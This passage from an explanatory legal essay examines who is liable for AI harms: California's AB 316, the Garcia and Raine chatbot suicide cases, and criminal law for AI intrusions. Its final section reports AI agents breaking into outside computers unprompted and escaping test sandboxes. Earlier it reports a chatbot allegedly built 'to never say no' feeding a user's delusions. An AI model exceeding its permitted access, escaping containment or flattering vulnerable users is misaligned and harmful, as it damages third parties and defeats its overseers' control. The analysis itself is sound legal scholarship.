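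Two business groups opposed the bill. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, they accepted its purpose but feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A September 2025 amendment was meant to clarify this. The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) lets defendants present any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

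The statute doesn't mention emergence, so its effect depends on which sense the company has in mind. On the most natural reading, it works like this:

| Sense of "emergent" | Does the ban apply? | What the company can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Unprogrammed: "Nobody wrote this, the AI did it by itself" | Yes | That something other than its system caused the harm |
| Collective: "The agents did it between them" | Yes, if the company developed, modified or used those agents | That another company or a person contributed |
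| Abrupt: "Smaller models couldn't do this" | No | That tests of earlier models gave no warning |
| Unanticipated: "We didn't expect it" | No | That a competent developer would not have expected this kind of harm |

So the ban removes the weakest version of the excuse but leaves the one a court would have taken seriously anyway. In California's own suit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, the state and OpenAI can still argue about whether the attack was foreseeable.

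The statute lets a company blame another "person or entity", but a court would probably not let the company use Air Canada's argument by calling its own AI an entity, because that would defeat the purpose of the ban. The statute clearly allows a company to blame a user.

### The chatbot cases: *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. She claimed that the design was defective and that the company had failed to give adequate warnings.

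In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court found the chatbot was a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says this question stayed open. The judge treated the app as a product, but only as far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas expressed in it. The judge was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the court assumes the claimant's allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury considered whether the design was defective or the death foreseeable.

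The distinction between the app and its ideas helps claimants who can trace a harm to a decision. A parent who says "The character told my son something terrible" sounds like they are complaining about words, but a complaint that the company built a character that pretends to be a real person and gave a child no way to report it is about design. It would be harder to make this kind of claim about an emergent answer that nobody can connect with any feature or reward.

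Calling an answer emergent can also undermine another defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers information that somebody else provided. If a company says its model produced an answer nobody had written, it will be harder for the company to argue that somebody else provided that answer.

### *Raine* and the cases that followed

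The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They thus deny in advance that emergent behaviour was involved. They also claim more about the company's state of mind than they need to, because a design can be both defective and unintended.

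The family suing OpenAI also points to an alternative design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI has technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, it answers the objection that nothing better was available, but it doesn't show that blocking would have been safer, because a person in crisis might get no help at all if the chatbot cut them off. A design that ended the conversation and connected the user with a person would be a stronger comparison.

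In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. One of its defences is that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's own misuse of the product, including unauthorised and "unforeseeable" use. It notes that its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from evading its safeguards. It also says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

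This defence relies on unexpected behaviour by the user rather than emergent behaviour by the model, so California's ban doesn't affect it. The two sides disagree about how to describe the use. OpenAI may not have foreseen that a particular boy would get round particular safeguards, but it was plainly foreseeable that teenagers would use ChatGPT and that some users would confide suicidal thoughts to it. The safeguards themselves suggest that OpenAI had foreseen this. The 100 referrals are evidence of care, but they are also evidence that the system had repeatedly detected that a person was in danger and continued the conversation.

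OpenAI has made a similar argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claimant will want the court to consider a broader kind of risk than one man's plan.

The defence is weaker still when the company has been warned about the particular user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint from a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that GPT-4o fed his delusions because OpenAI had designed it "to never say no". She also alleges that in August 2025 an automated system flagged him for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and closed his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. If she can prove the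 second allegation, it hardly matters whether the flattery was emergent, because her case can rest on the employee's decision to restore the account despite the warning.

The coordination order of the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) brings *Raine* and similar cases from San Francisco and elsewhere in California before one judge. There were 12 cases at that stage, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers for the claimants told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 4 August the judge, Ethan Schulman, took the early, administrative step of approving a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT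 product liability cases* (2026).

One of the first disputes may be whether product liability law applies at all. It traditionally covers only products, and the National Law Review notes that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these proceedings as a "software based service". If OpenAI wins that point, the families will have to rely on negligence, which depends more on what the company should have foreseen.

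### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Criminal law depends more on what people intended, but AI agents have now broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes a series of such attacks since July 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, all without their creators' knowledge. Courts have not fully tested how existing law applies to these attacks.

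The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, though the intention need not concern any particular computer. A later section of the British act covers people who are reckless about the damage they do, but they must still know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

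Failing to foresee how much damage a program will do is not always a legal defence. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet. It multiplied much faster than he had expected and brought thousands of machines to a halt. He argued that he had never intended the damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law at the time required only that he had intended the unauthorised access, and he had designed the program to break into computers.

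If engineers test an agent's hacking skill in a sandbox and intend it to attack only the targets inside, they have told it to break into computers that they are allowed to attack. If the agent gets out, it is hard to find anyone who intended the access that the law forbids. The agent may have written in its reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, as some of OpenAI's did, but the law doesn't treat it as a person who can commit a crime. Engineers who restart a test after earlier escapes may be taking an unreasonable risk, but that doesn't mean they intend the result. Prosecutors would have a better case if they could show that somebody was almost certain the agents would get out and deliberately avoided finding out.

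Calo foresaw this difficulty in 2015 and suggested a new minor offence for people who deploy a technology capable of a specific harm, if that harm occurs. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone had expected it. He thought this might discourage people from using dangerous technology without a good reason. But it would punish careful and careless developers alike, which is why criminal law usually avoids liability without fault. Balkin mentions that the law could instead pretend the machine had a guilty mind, in order to hold its owner or designer responsible as an employer or accomplice. That would require a rule for deciding what the machine had "intended", and a company could spend years arguing about it.

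Victims can sue for negligence without proving intent, but American courts have often refused to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Calo describes how courts used this rule to protect software companies from claims over lost data. The money a company spends cleaning up after an intrusion is also a purely financial loss. If a court applied the rule strictly, the company might recover nothing even if it proved that the attack was foreseeable and the developer was careless.
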